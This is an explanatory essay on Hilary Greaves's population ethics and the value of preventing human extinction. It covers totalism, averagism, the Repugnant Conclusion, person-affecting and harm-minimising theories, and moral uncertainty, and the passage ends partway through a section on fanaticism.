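# Hilary Greaves on person-affecting views and the value of preventing human extinction

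## Two views of how bad human extinction would be

Hilary Greaves is a philosopher at the University of Oxford who works on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people ever live and who they are. From 2017 to 2022 Greaves was the founding director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre on how to do the most good with limited resources. Part of that research concerns how much effort should go into preventing human extinction. The answer depends on whether a world is worse for lacking happy people who could have existed.

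Greaves (2016) puts the problem most directly in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, a lecture given on 10 June 2016 at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (the slides are dated 29 April). Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so Greaves uses "extinction risk" to mean the risk that this happens early, say within the next 100 to 200 years, from a natural cause such as an asteroid or a human one such as nuclear war or synthetic biology. Early extinction could be bad because of the suffering involved, and also because the people who would have lived afterwards never will. Nobody disputes that the suffering is bad, so the argument is over whether it is also bad that those people never live.

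On what Greaves calls the "dismissive view", the missing lives are no loss, because a person who never exists can't lose anything. Greaves wrote in the lecture's abstract that, apart from the suffering involved, extinction seems in one clear sense "victimless". On this view, the remaining badness is "relatively moderate", and a moderate harm that is very unlikely isn't worth much worry. "Moderate" is too mild a word for the death of everyone alive, and a defender of the view could fairly add the years that living people would lose, which the slide leaves out. Even with those years included, the harm stays within the range of very large disasters.

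On the "serious view", the loss of future lives accounts for nearly all of the badness of extinction. Greaves suggests, as an illustration, that this loss might equal 100,000 times the value of improving all lives by 10% for a century. Improving every life by a tenth for a century is worth about a tenth of a century of human life, so 100,000 such improvements are worth about 10,000 centuries, or a million years of humanity at its present size and quality. If so, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal.

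Greaves sides with the serious view and argues for it roughly by elimination. The dismissive view depends on a theory of value that nobody can state precisely without absurdity, while the theory that yields the serious view is "(arguably) the front-runner".

### Ranking worlds with different people in them

An axiology ranks states of affairs as better or worse. A state of affairs here covers the whole history of the universe, so its population is everyone who ever lives. An axiology alone doesn't determine what anyone ought to do. People who believe in inviolable rights, or who think they may put their own family first, can still ask which outcomes are better. Greaves argues in *Population axiology*, a 2017 survey, that every plausible moral theory needs such a ranking somewhere.

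Suppose Ann and Ben exist whatever happens. Their lifetime well-being is 10 and 6 in one outcome, and 8 and 9 in the other. The totals are 16 and 17, and the averages are 8 and 8.5. Totals and averages always rank outcomes for these two people the same way, because each average is the total divided by two. For simplicity, Greaves assumes that more well-being is better in a fixed population like this one, setting aside theories that give extra weight to equality or to the worst off.

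Rankings by total and by average well-being can differ when populations differ in size. Four people at well-being 6 have a higher total than two people at 10 (24 against 20) but a lower average (6 against 10). According to totalism, one state of affairs is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being, so the state with four people is better. Averagism ranks by average well-being and therefore favors the state with two. If *n* is the number of people and *w* is their average well-being, value is *n* × *w* under totalism and *w* under averagism. Totalism also needs a zero point on the scale, usually the level at which a life becomes worth living. A ranking that covers populations of different sizes is called a population axiology, and we need one to compare a short human history with a long one.

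Many people think both theories are wrong about adding new people. If a third person at 8 is added to two people at 10, who are unaffected, the total rises from 20 to 28 and the average falls to about 9.3. A totalist must therefore call the addition an improvement, and an averagist must call it a change for the worse. According to the principle of neutrality, it is neither better nor worse. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". In *Repugnant Interventions*, a 2015 talk to effective altruists, she traced the appeal of neutrality to a contrast between child mortality and contraception. A child who dies young loses the rest of a life, but when a couple avoids a pregnancy, no child exists to suffer that loss.

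Few people stay neutral about adding the third person if that person's life would be one of unrelieved suffering, say at −10. The asymmetry is the claim that adding this person makes the world worse, although adding a person at +10 would not make it better. Theories that try to preserve these intuitions are called person-affecting views. They share the idea that adding a happy person does not in itself improve the world, since nobody would have been worse off without the addition. Applied to extinction, this idea leads to the dismissive view.

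Arguing that something isn't bad because it has no victim runs into a well-known difficulty. Suppose a pregnant woman can take a treatment that will raise her child's well-being from 5 to 8. She clearly should. Another woman, not yet pregnant, can conceive now and have a child at 5, or wait a few months and have a different child at 8. Derek Parfit, whose work in the 1980s more or less founded population ethics, held that the change of identity makes no difference, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* says most people would probably find most plausible. On his view, she should wait. But if she doesn't, it is hard to say who is worse off, because her child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed. This is the non-identity problem, and it extends well beyond family planning. Greaves pointed out in an 80,000 Hours podcast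 interview (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*) that a delay of a second can change which sperm fertilises an egg, so almost anything we do changes who will live later.

If "no victim" meant "no loss", it would excuse far too much, but that doesn't refute the dismissive view. Narrow person-affecting views compare well-being only for the same people across outcomes, so they cannot count waiting as better. Wide views also compare different people, so they can compare the child at well-being level 8 with the child at level 5 and count waiting as better. Extinction leaves no people to compare with the missing generations. A wide view could therefore be right about the pregnancy and still count the missing generations as no loss, provided someone can turn it into a coherent theory, which Greaves doubted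 in 2016.

### What a tiny reduction in risk is worth to a totalist

For a totalist the calculation is short. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, a paper on why effects on the far future should dominate today's most important decisions, give several estimates of how many people are still to come. Their most cautious, the "restricted estimate", is 10¹⁴ lives: 10,000 centuries with ten billion lives in each, and no chance at all of settling space or of conscious computers. (That is the same million years as in the lecture.) Suppose some measure lowers the near-term risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, and

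10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶.

The measure is worth a million lives saved. On the paper's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives it is worth ten quadrillion.

These are expected values. A measure like this has a one in a hundred million chance of preventing extinction, so it will almost certainly make no difference. Ordinary pessimism about humanity's prospects doesn't change the expected values much. Greaves and MacAskill note that even a 50% credence that there will be no future people only halves the expected number of future people.

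The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a life that never starts is a loss on a par with a life cut short. Equating the reduction with lives *saved* requires this, and the dismissive view denies it. The second is that future lives are good on average, which Greaves and MacAskill state openly ("significantly positive welfare"). If the future would be bad in expectation, the same calculation would give the reduction a negative value, and they accept that lowering the risk of extinction would then no longer be good.

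In the 2018 interview, Greaves said that whether this assumption holds is partly a philosophical question, because it depends on what makes a life good. On some views the best possible condition is to have no frustrated preferences, and someone who never exists has none, so non-existence is as good as any life could be. Greaves called such views "pretty wacky". That seems fair, but it addresses only the philosophical part of the question. Someone with ordinary ideas about happiness could still expect the coming centuries to hold more misery than joy, and nothing in population ethics shows that they are wrong. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that the size of the average matters as well as its sign, because even someone confident that survival is good needs to know how good it is before ranking it against other priorities.

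### Why not the average?

Under averagism, whether extinction would be bad depends on how future people's wellbeing would compare with the average so far. Suppose ten people have lived, with an average wellbeing of 5. If ten more would live at 7, the overall average would rise to 6, so extinction would be a loss. If they would live at 3, the average would fall to 4, so extinction would be the better outcome even though those lives would be worth living.

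Greaves has two arguments for dropping averagism altogether. One is that it implies the Sadistic Conclusion, which says that it is sometimes better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are. If ten people each have a welfare of 10, adding one person in misery, at −10, lowers the average to about 8.2, while adding ten people at 5 lowers it to 7.5. An averagist therefore has to prefer adding the one miserable person. Robert Wiblin, who hosted the interview, offered a simpler case that Greaves thought was probably better. In a world where everyone's life is awful, adding people whose lives are slightly less awful raises the average, so averagism counts it as progress.

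The other argument is the Egyptology objection. The average has to include everyone who ever lives, even the long dead. Imagine a couple whose child would have a well-being of 6. If everyone else in history averages 5, then on this view having the child improves the world. But if archaeologists discover that the ancient Egyptians flourished, and the true average is 7, having the child makes the world worse. It is hard to believe that the value of a new life could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and this is a problem whatever the true average is. Totalism avoids it because each life adds only its own well-being to the total.

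### The Repugnant Conclusion

Totalism also has an awkward implication: however many people a population contains and however good their lives, some larger population whose lives are only just worth living would be better. Suppose A contains ten people, each with a welfare of 100, and Z contains 100,001 people, each with a welfare of 0.01. Total welfare is 1,000 in A and 1,000.01 in Z, so totalism implies that Z is better. Parfit named this implication the Repugnant Conclusion, and for most people it is the main reason to reject totalism.

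Greaves replies in part that the conclusion is about imaginary populations and does not imply that we should crowd the Earth. In the second half of the Cambridge lecture, Greaves even sketches a totalist argument for having *fewer* people in the near term. Scientific progress probably speeds up as the population grows, whereas improvement in institutions depends more on how much time passes, so a larger population may acquire dangerous technologies before it can manage them. Greaves did not regard this argument as conclusive, but it shows that a totalist may in practice advise against a larger population.

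The stronger reply is that theories designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion have worse implications. Critical-level theories, for instance, subtract a constant from each added person's well-being. With a critical level of 5, a person at 3 contributes −2, so a vast population of barely worthwhile lives has negative value. But ten people at 3 then contribute −20, while one person at −10 contributes only −15. On this theory, adding the one person is better, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again. Lowering the critical level makes this less glaring but brings back a close variant of the Repugnant Conclusion, with lives barely above the new level.

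Compromises in which extra people count for less as the population grows fare no better. One version behaves like averagism once the population is large, so it has the same problem. Another, which Theodore Sider devised only as a counterexample, gives the best-off person full weight and each worse-off person progressively less. If Jim's welfare is 100 and Bob's is 20, this theory implies that moving both to 60 makes things worse, which hardly anyone could accept. Greaves's survey also reports formal proofs that no theory can satisfy all the relevant intuitions. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is one way to avoid the conflict in every one of these proofs.

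There are also reasons to distrust the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. "A life barely worth living" brings to mind decades of bland food and piped music, but Greaves observed in the interview that it also describes a delightful life lasting one second, or a life of ecstasies and agonies that almost cancel out. People may react differently to Z depending on which of these lives it contains. They may also take the phrase to mean a bad life, when by definition it is a good one. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that the opposition rests on a bare intuition open to several distorting influences. The objections to averagism also appeal to intuition, so too much distrust of intuitions would weaken them as well. However, the Sadistic Conclusion arises even in a world of twenty people, so the difficulty of picturing enormous numbers can't explain the reaction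 against it.

Specialist opinion has moved some way in this direction. In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 scholars including Greaves state that a theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion to be adequate. This is thin evidence for totalism. According to Spears (2021), one of the signatories, some of them think the conclusion is true, some are unsure, and others think it makes no sense. In 2018 Greaves judged it "not actually that bad once you've seen what the alternatives are", but conceded that reasonable people could disagree.

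Someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't have to accept the dismissive view. If the critical level is still 5 and future people would live at 8 on average, each adds an average of 3. With 10¹⁴ of them, the total is enormous, so extinction is still a catastrophe far beyond the suffering it causes. The missing lives count for nothing only if adding happy lives is neutral, and the Repugnant Conclusion is no argument for that neutrality.

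## Greaves's objections to person-affecting theories

The thought behind the dismissive view makes a short argument:

1. An outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone.
2. Never existing is not worse for anyone.
3. So the absence of future people does not make extinction worse.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to give up a premise. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, call the first premise the Person-Affecting Restriction and report that many people have found it evident. *Narrowly person-affecting axiology* quotes Parfit's wording of it, that an outcome "cannot be worse if this outcome would be worse for no one", and notes that he thought he had rejected the idea in the 1980s. The usual reason for rejecting it is the non-identity problem, in which a woman who conceives now instead of waiting makes things worse for nobody.

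Greaves has also challenged the second premise, which most people find harder to doubt.

### Can it be better for someone to exist?

According to existence comparativism, existing can be better for a person than never existing, so someone with a good life who feels lucky to have been born is right. In *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Greaves said she was "pretty sympathetic" to this view. She also thought that anyone who accepts it will find it very hard to avoid something like totalism, since extinction would then be worse for everyone who would otherwise have had a good life.

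Many philosophers think comparativism makes no sense. Their main argument assumes that if world A is better for Rob than world B, this would still have been true had B come about. It also assumes that nothing can be better or worse for Rob unless he exists, just as nobody can talk to him unless he exists. Now suppose B is a world where Rob was never born. By the second assumption, it isn't true in B that A is better for him. By the first, it isn't true in A either.

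Greaves and John Cusbert reply in *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022) that this argument would also rule out ordinary comparisons. Suppose Rob went to school in A, never went to school in B, and was never born in C. Everyone agrees that A is better for Rob than B. But Rob doesn't exist in C, so by the second assumption it isn't true in C that A is better for him than B, and by the first it isn't true anywhere. One of the assumptions must therefore be false, whether or not existence can be better for someone than non-existence.

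Greaves and Cusbert argue for dropping the second. The grammar of a sentence is a poor guide to what has to exist for it to be true. For example, "the average woman has 2.2 children" can be true although there is no such woman. "Better for Rob" might likewise compare two possible lives, where a life is an abstract type that somebody may or may not live. Nobody lives Rob's unschooled life, yet we can compare it with his real one. The comparativist adds an empty or "null" life and holds that Rob's real life is better than that.

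A life without school still contains friendships and illnesses that determine how good it would be, but the null life contains nothing, so it is unclear what could give it any value for Rob, even a value of zero. Bykvist, in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, holds that nothing has value for you if you don't exist, "not even neutral value". Bader, in *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, also finds comparativism metaphysically problematic, and concludes that a theory built only on what is good for persons can't be used to compare populations of different sizes. When Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, raised a similar worry, Greaves answered that even unlived lives must exist in the abstract if anyone is to compare them. But she granted that "one could go either way" on whether the null life can be included in such comparisons.

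That concession seems right. The 2022 chapter defends comparativism as coherent, "whether true or false", and according to Koehler and colleagues' interview its two authors disagree about whether to favour it. So the second premise of the victimless argument has not been refuted, but its defenders can no longer treat it as a point of logic. Totalists don't need to refute it, because they can instead reject the first premise and hold that an extra happy life makes the world better without being better for anyone. Bader objects that they would then want happy people for the world's sake rather than for the people's own, but this is an objection to the motive for totalism, not to its ranking of outcomes.

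### Turning neutrality into a ranking

Greaves's main case against the dismissive view doesn't depend on comparativism. If adding happy people is neutral, some complete theory of which outcomes are better should make it neutral, and she looks for one. She doesn't spell out what each candidate implies about extinction, so the verdicts below are derived from the theories' rules. A case from Jonathan Glover simplifies this, and Roberts (2025) sets it out with numbers in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* Everyone alive can take a pill that makes their lives as good as possible but leaves them infertile, so they will be the last generation. Their welfare is 10 with the pill and 8 without it, but without it a far larger number of people live later, also at 10. Nobody dies early, so the only objection to the pill is that these later people never exist, which a totalist considers decisive.

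The simplest candidate is the principle of equal existence, on which adding a person without affecting anyone else gives an outcome exactly as good as the original. On this principle the later generations add no value, and a world with everyone at 8 is worse than one with everyone at 10, so taking the pill is better. But John Broome showed that the principle can't be true. It implies that adding a person at 5 to a population is exactly as good as adding the same person at 100, since each result is exactly as good as the original population. But the two results aren't equally good, because they contain the same people and one person is 95 points better off in the second. Restricting the principle to people with good lives doesn't help, since 5 and 100 are both good lives.

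A second approach is to say that only some people count.

*Presentism* counts only people alive now. It favours the pill and would also give no weight to a disaster that killed everyone in 2200, since nobody alive now would still be living then. Greaves asks us to imagine two futures with equally many people, none of them born yet. Everyone lives in bliss in one future and in hell in the other. A presentist has to call these equally good, which is absurd, and Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of the view.

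*Actualism*, perhaps the most popular of these theories, counts only people who actually exist at some time. Whether it ranks taking the pill as better therefore depends on whether people take it. If they do, the later generations never exist, and taking it was better. If they don't, the later generations do exist, their good lives count, and refusing was better. An adequate ranking shouldn't depend on which outcome comes about. Greaves's own counterexample shows the same problem. Suppose the alternatives are a blissful future and a mediocre one, with no people in common. If the mediocre future comes about, only its inhabitants count, so actualism implies that it is better than the blissful one.

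*Necessitarianism* counts only those who will exist whichever option we choose. It too favours the pill. But adding an option can change who counts. Suppose Xavier has welfare 9 and Yasmin 100 in A, while Xavier has 10 and Yasmin 1 in B. With only these options, both people count, and A is far better. Now suppose there is also an option C, in which Yasmin is never born. She no longer exists in every option, so only Xavier counts, and B becomes better than A. It is hard to see why adding C should make Yasmin's loss of 99 points in B irrelevant. And because small events alter who is conceived, hardly anyone in the further future exists in every option, so for long-range questions this theory comes close to presentism.

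### Minimising harm

Harm minimisation is the most interesting candidate, because everyone who exists in an outcome counts. A person is harmed in an outcome to the extent that he or she could have been better off in some other available outcome. If *w*(*x*, A) is the well-being of person *x* in outcome A, and *m*(*x*) is the highest well-being *x* has in any available outcome, then

harm to *x* in A = *m*(*x*) − *w*(*x*, A).

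The best outcome is the one with the least total harm to the people who exist in it. People who don't exist in an outcome aren't harmed in it, so failing to create a happy person harms no one. Without the pill, each person alive today is harmed by 2, while later people aren't harmed, since 10 is the best they could have had. Nobody is harmed if the pill is taken, so that outcome is better.

This theory faces the non-identity problem. Suppose ten people live at welfare level 100 in one future, and ten different people live at level 5 in another. Nobody exists in both futures, so everyone has the best life available to them. There is no harm in either future, so the theory ranks them equally. Greaves regards this as the theory's most serious fault.

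Christopher Meacham's 2012 theory, which the survey mentions only briefly, avoids this problem and gives the results that a wide person-affecting view was meant to give. It matches people across outcomes, pairing each person at welfare level 5 with a counterpart at 100 and counting the 95-point gap as a harm to the person at 5. The mediocre future therefore contains 950 units of harm and the blissful one contains none. If humanity dies out, no one is left to pair with the missing people, so their absence counts as no harm.

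Harm minimisation still has a problem. Jacob Ross has pointed out that it gives us a reason not to create a person with an excellent life if that person could have had an even better one. Greaves calls this "arguably implausible", and it looks worse when applied to extinction. Suppose the options are painless extinction, a future in which a thousand people live at a welfare level of 80, and a future in which the same thousand live at 90, with everyone alive today equally well off in all three. The harm is 0, 10,000 and 0. Extinction ties with the best future and beats the one at 80, however happy its inhabitants are. A defender can answer that we should then aim for 90, but we can't simply choose the best possible future. Almost any future we actually get could have been better, so the theory would rank extinction above nearly all of them, which is much more radical than the dismissive view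 it was meant to support.

Ross and Larry Temkin have suggested that minimising harm is only one part of what makes outcomes better, and that some other principle covers futures that have no people in common. Greaves worries that the combined theory may no longer be neutral about adding people, which was the motivation for a person-affecting theory in the first place. She adds that no one can judge this until the whole theory is written down.

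### Refusing to compare

The last option in the survey is that outcomes with different populations can't be compared, so neither is better and they aren't equally good. Narveson's remark that a preference for more or fewer people is "a matter of taste" suggests this view. Broome's argument doesn't apply to it, because the view doesn't imply that any other population is exactly as good as the original one.

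Greaves's counterexample is a world in which adding one person would turn everyone else's life from bliss to hell. Surely adding that person makes things worse, but this theory implies that it doesn't, because the two populations differ by one person. Bader's milder version, on which only populations of different sizes are incomparable, has the same implication.

The theory yields no verdict on the pill, which a defender may not mind. Oddly, it also yields no verdict if humanity dies out in agony, because that history contains fewer people than one in which we survive. So the theory can't support the dismissive view, which at least treats the suffering of extinction as making things worse.

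### When only the bad lives register

So far the future has contained only happy people. A real one would contain some miserable ones, and for anyone who accepts the asymmetry this could matter enormously. Suppose humanity's survival would mean 1,000 further lives, 990 of them at +80 and 10 at −50. A totalist adds them up:

990 × 80 − 10 × 50 = 78,700.

If happy lives add nothing and miserable lives still count against the world, the same future is worth −500, which is worse than extinction at 0. Making the happy lives happier or more numerous does not change this, and even a single miserable life in a future of billions would be enough to make extinction better. In an early draft of their longtermism paper, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that person-affecting views tend to treat extinction as moderately bad or neutral, or, if they include the asymmetry, "possibly as a good thing".

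The word "possibly" is warranted because the calculation assumes more than the asymmetry does. The asymmetry concerns adding one person, happy or miserable, to a world that is otherwise the same. It doesn't settle how to value adding happy and miserable people together. Happy lives might cancel out miserable ones even though they can't make the world better than it was to begin with. In that case, the 79,200 points of happiness more than offset the 500 of misery, the future counts as neutral, and extinction isn't an improvement.

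Mogensen has argued that the asymmetry doesn't support anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong or regrettable to bring people into existence. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, reaches a similar conclusion about the argument of David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist. Benatar starts from a different asymmetry, between absent pain and absent pleasure. Draper accepts that this asymmetry may well be real but denies that it implies we would be better off never having been born.

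However, the cancelling idea conflicts with neutrality. Imagine a world that contains only the ten people at −50. If happy lives can offset misery, then adding 990 happy people, without helping the ten in any way, raises the world's value from −500 to 0. Adding happy people would then be an improvement, which neutrality was supposed to rule out. Someone who holds the asymmetry seems to have to choose between giving up some neutrality and welcoming extinction.

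### Does the argument by elimination succeed?

In the 2016 talk, Greaves concluded that "there's no coherent person-affecting axiology". Her survey a year later doesn't support such a strong claim. In it, she calls only the principle of equal existence "all but self-contradictory". The other theories are coherent but have implications she finds implausible, some wildly so. The talk also left out harm minimisation, which in Meacham's form is the hardest of the theories to dismiss. Its main structural oddity is that adding an option can change how two others compare, but Greaves acknowledges in the survey that a few philosophers regard this as a virtue.

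Once the objection is that person-affecting theories are implausible rather than incoherent, their implications have to be weighed against those of rival theories, and totalism has a well-known implausible implication of its own, the Repugnant Conclusion. The survey's abstract describes the choice as one of "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up". Ranking a hellish future as equal to a blissful one seems much harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking extinction above an excellent but improvable future also seems harder to accept, though by less. Incomparability is probably the easiest to accept if it is weakened so that only some differences in population make outcomes incomparable. Greaves allows that there may be some incompleteness of this kind.

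Another weakness of arguing by elimination is that someone can always propose a better theory. Roberts, whose earlier work the survey lists under harm minimisation, did so in a 2025 paper responding to Jeff McMahan. McMahan thinks extinction would be the worst thing that could practically happen, partly because of what the people who never exist would miss. Roberts agrees with much of this. She holds that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a good life is better for a person than never existing. So she rejects the second premise of the victimless argument, as a comparativist must.

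Roberts denies that every loss counts morally. On her "loss distinction thesis", a loss that a person suffers in some outcome counts against that outcome only if the person exists there at some time. A miserable child's loss counts because the child exists in the outcome where the loss occurs. A happy child who is never born also loses something, but that loss doesn't count, since it occurs in an outcome where the child never exists. The thesis gives Roberts the asymmetry, and it implies that extinction is no worse than survival if everyone who does exist fares equally well either way. It also shows that comparativism doesn't lead to totalism as directly as Greaves suggested in the interview.

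Roberts escapes Broome's argument by restricting neutrality. Adding a person at 5 is neutral only if no available outcome is better for that person. If the same person could have lived at 100, the life at 5 involves a loss that counts, so that outcome needn't be as good as the original. But then whether adding a life at 5 is neutral depends on what else was available, which is the feature Greaves objected to in harm minimisation. Roberts's theory also faces the non-identity problem. Roberts holds that an outcome can be worse only if someone in it could have fared better. Suppose the only options are a blissful future and a mediocre one, with no people in common. The people in the mediocre future have lives worth living and no better alternative, so on this condition their future isn't worse than the blissful one. (A hellish future can still be worse, since its inhabitants would be better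 off never existing.) Roberts's theory is more careful than presentism, but most people would still think it gets this case wrong.

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), Elliott Thornley argues against every view on which, other things being equal, we may create people with good lives but don't have to. When we are choosing between creating a child with a barely good life and creating a different child with a wonderful one, narrow views permit either choice, while wide views require us to create the child with the wonderful life.

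Thornley argues against narrow views by adding a third option. Suppose we could create only the first child, with welfare 1, only the second, with welfare 100, or both, with welfare 10 each. A narrow view might still permit creating only the first child, although that child could have had welfare 10 and the second child a good life too. Or it might permit creating both, although the second child would then have 90 less welfare than if created alone. If it forbids both of these choices, then adding the option of creating both, which is itself wrong, makes it wrong to create only the first child, which was permissible before.

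One objection to wide views splits the choice in two, so that we first decide whether to create the child at 1 and later decide whether to create the child at 100. Taken separately, each decision seems permissible either way. But if we create the first child and not the second, we produce the outcome that a wide view forbids when we make a single choice. A defender of the wide view has to say either that the timing of the decisions affects what is permissible, or that parents who have had one child can be obliged to have a happier one later.

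Thornley thinks his argument supports doing more to prevent extinction this century. It is broader than Greaves's because it doesn't depend on having examined every theory, and it concerns what we may do as well as which outcomes are better. But it still relies on showing that person-affecting theories have unwelcome implications, some of which their defenders already accept. Someone who agrees with Meacham that adding an option can properly change the status of the existing ones won't be much troubled by another case of this.

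## What to do when unsure which theory is right

Every theory considered so far has implications that are hard to accept. Parfit hoped that someone would find a theory without such implications, which he called Theory X. Philosophers have since proved several impossibility theorems, each showing that no population axiology can meet all of a particular set of compelling conditions.

One simple proof of the Repugnant Conclusion starts with ten people at a welfare level of 100. Suppose 999,990 people are added at level 1, where lives are barely worth living, without affecting the ten. Surely this doesn't make the world worse. The mixed population has a total welfare of 1,000,990. A million people at 1.01 would be an equally large population with a higher total (1,010,000), shared equally, so surely it would be better. But then the original ten can't be at least as good as the million at 1.01.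 If they were, they would also be better than the mixed population, and adding the extra people would have made the world worse. So unless the ten and the million can't be compared, the million barely worthwhile lives are better.

Many philosophers respond that adding worthwhile lives can sometimes make the world worse. Greaves notes in her survey that this isn't enough, because some of Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems don't assume otherwise and instead rule out the Sadistic Conclusion. But every known theorem assumes that the Repugnant Conclusion, or something close to it, is false, so accepting it avoids them all. Totalism meets all their other conditions, which is a serious point in its favour, but the theorems don't settle which condition to give up. Some philosophers would rather say that betterness is vague or incomplete, or that how two outcomes compare depends on what else is available.

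### Averaging over theories

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, conclude that any "honest inquirer" has to be uncertain, and they ask how such a person should choose. Their proposal is to treat uncertainty about value like uncertainty about facts. People lock their bikes even when the chance of theft that day is below 5%, because losing a bike is much worse than turning a key. In the same way, a theory you think is probably false should sway you if much more is at stake according to it. The expected moral value (EMV) of an option A is its value according to each theory, weighted by your credence in that theory:

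EMV(A) = *c*₁*V*₁(A) + *c*₂*V*₂(A) + …

Here *c*₁ is your credence in the first theory and *V*₁(A) is the value of A if that theory is true.

As an illustration, suppose you have 1% credence in totalism and 99% in a view that is neutral about new lives. Saving one present life is worth 1 on both. You could fund the tiny reduction in extinction risk that is worth a million lives to a totalist. To keep things simple, suppose it is worth nothing on the neutral view, ignoring the present people it might protect. Its expected moral value is

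0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10,000.

So it is as good as saving 10,000 people alive today, although you are 99% sure that it is worthless.

### Why large numbers favour totalism

Greaves and Ord's own extinction case is a choice between a safe policy and a risky one that makes present people slightly better off. Let *g* be the total gain to present people from the risky policy, *p* the extra probability of extinction, *n* the number of future people and *w* their average well-being. On totalism the safe policy is better by *pnw* − *g*. On presentism only the gain matters, so the risky policy is better by *g*. With credence *c* in totalism and the rest in presentism, the safe policy's advantage in expected moral value is

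*c*(*pnw* − *g*) − (1 − *c*)*g* = *cpnw* − *g*.

As *n* grows, the first term grows without limit while *g* stays the same. So for any nonzero *c*, however small, the safe policy wins if there are enough future people. Greaves and Ord say that totalism then "overpowers" its rival.

They also estimate whether real populations are large enough. Suppose humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion people per century. Suppose also that everyone alive today could lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being, a total of seven million lives' worth. To a totalist, the reduction is worth 700 million lives. Making the sacrifice therefore has higher expected moral value than not making it if your credence in totalism is above 1%.

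The general result covers averagism, theories on which extra people count for less as the population grows, presentism and necessitarianism. Any of these that favours the risky policy does so only by a limited amount, however many future people there could be. The result also requires that theories give measurable values, that they rank all outcomes without cycles, and that the scale used to compare them doesn't change with the size of the population. Greaves and Ord leave out actualism for simplicity, and say that including it would not change the result. Views on which different populations can't be compared, such as Bader's, are a bigger omission. Greaves and Ord say they have "very little idea" how to handle such theories in general, so their argument doesn't settle what someone torn between totalism and incomparability should do.

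### Theories that pull the other way

Critical-level theories are not overpowered, since their values also grow without limit. Splitting your credence among several of them gives the same expected value as putting all of it in one theory whose critical level is their average, weighted by credence. For example, 40% credence in totalism, whose critical level is zero, and 10% in a theory with a level of 10 are equivalent to 50% credence in a theory with a level of 2. Survival would then be better than extinction if future people had a welfare level of 8. With the two credences swapped, the averaged level would be 8, and a future of people with a welfare level of 7 would count as worse than extinction. Greaves and Ord think it reasonable to expect future lives to be above the averaged level.

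They doubt that any other serious theory could resist. To do so, a theory would have to favour the risky policy more and more strongly, without limit, as the threatened population grows. They admit that they have no proof that no such theory exists, and some versions of the asymmetry seem to qualify. The future of 1,000 people discussed earlier was worth 78,700 to a totalist, but −500 if only its ten miserable lives count. With 1% credence in totalism and 99% in this asymmetric view, survival is worth

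0.01 × 78,700 − 0.99 × 500 = 292,

so it narrowly beats extinction. If 100 of the 1,000 lives were miserable, the two values would be 67,000 and −5,000, and survival would be worth −4,280. Having a billion times as many people would multiply both theories' values by a billion and leave the verdict unchanged. The claim that any nonzero credence in totalism is enough therefore fails for this view. What matters is how much misery the future holds and how much credence each theory deserves. (If happy lives can cancel out miserable ones, the asymmetric view counts this future as neutral, and totalism wins again.)

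Harm minimisation isn't on Greaves and Ord's list either, and it can have the same effect, because the total harm in an improvable future also grows without limit as the number of people grows. So the result is strong against views that give no weight to future people, but much weaker against views on which most of the futures we could get are objectionable in some way.

### Is there a common scale?

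Expected moral value requires a common unit of value across theories. Suppose outcome A contains four people at welfare level 50 and outcome B contains sixteen at 25. On totalism, B is better by 200 (400 versus 200), while on averagism, A is better by 25. With equal credence in the two theories, B has the higher expected value if we use these numbers. But averagism doesn't fix a scale, so we could equally write its values as 50 million and 25 million, and then A would have the higher expected value. Some philosophers, including John Broome, conclude that such comparisons between theories have no basis.

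At least for totalism and presentism, it is natural to give a saved present life the same value on both theories, as in the illustration, because they agree about what makes a present person's life go better and differ only over whether future people count too. But suppose a present life counts for 1,000 times as much on the neutral view as on totalism. Saving one person now then has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1,000, or about 990, and the reduction in extinction risk is worth only about ten present lives.

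Another approach treats the stakes as equal under every theory by setting the gap between each theory's best and worst options to 1. If the choice is between reducing the risk and saving 5,000 people today, reducing the risk scores 0.01 and saving them scores 0.99. The number of future people does not affect these scores. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that totalism overpowers its rivals on only some versions of this approach.

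In her 2020 interview with Koehler and colleagues, Greaves said that there is no recipe for setting the scale, so each person has to choose it. She admitted that this is unsettlingly arbitrary, but thought we face the same problem when we choose probabilities without clear evidence. The comparison helps to show that the method isn't meaningless. But if each person chooses the scale, two people with identical credences could reach opposite verdicts about extinction risk without either making a mistake.

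### Fanaticism

Even with an agreed scale, it may seem fanatical to let a theory you think is almost certainly false decide what you do. The standard example is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for your wallet. However little you believe the promise, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value if the reward is large enough. Greaves and Ord accept that something has gone wrong in cases like this. They also say that a tiny credence that it is very good to set cats on fire shouldn't outweigh near-certainty that it is very bad.

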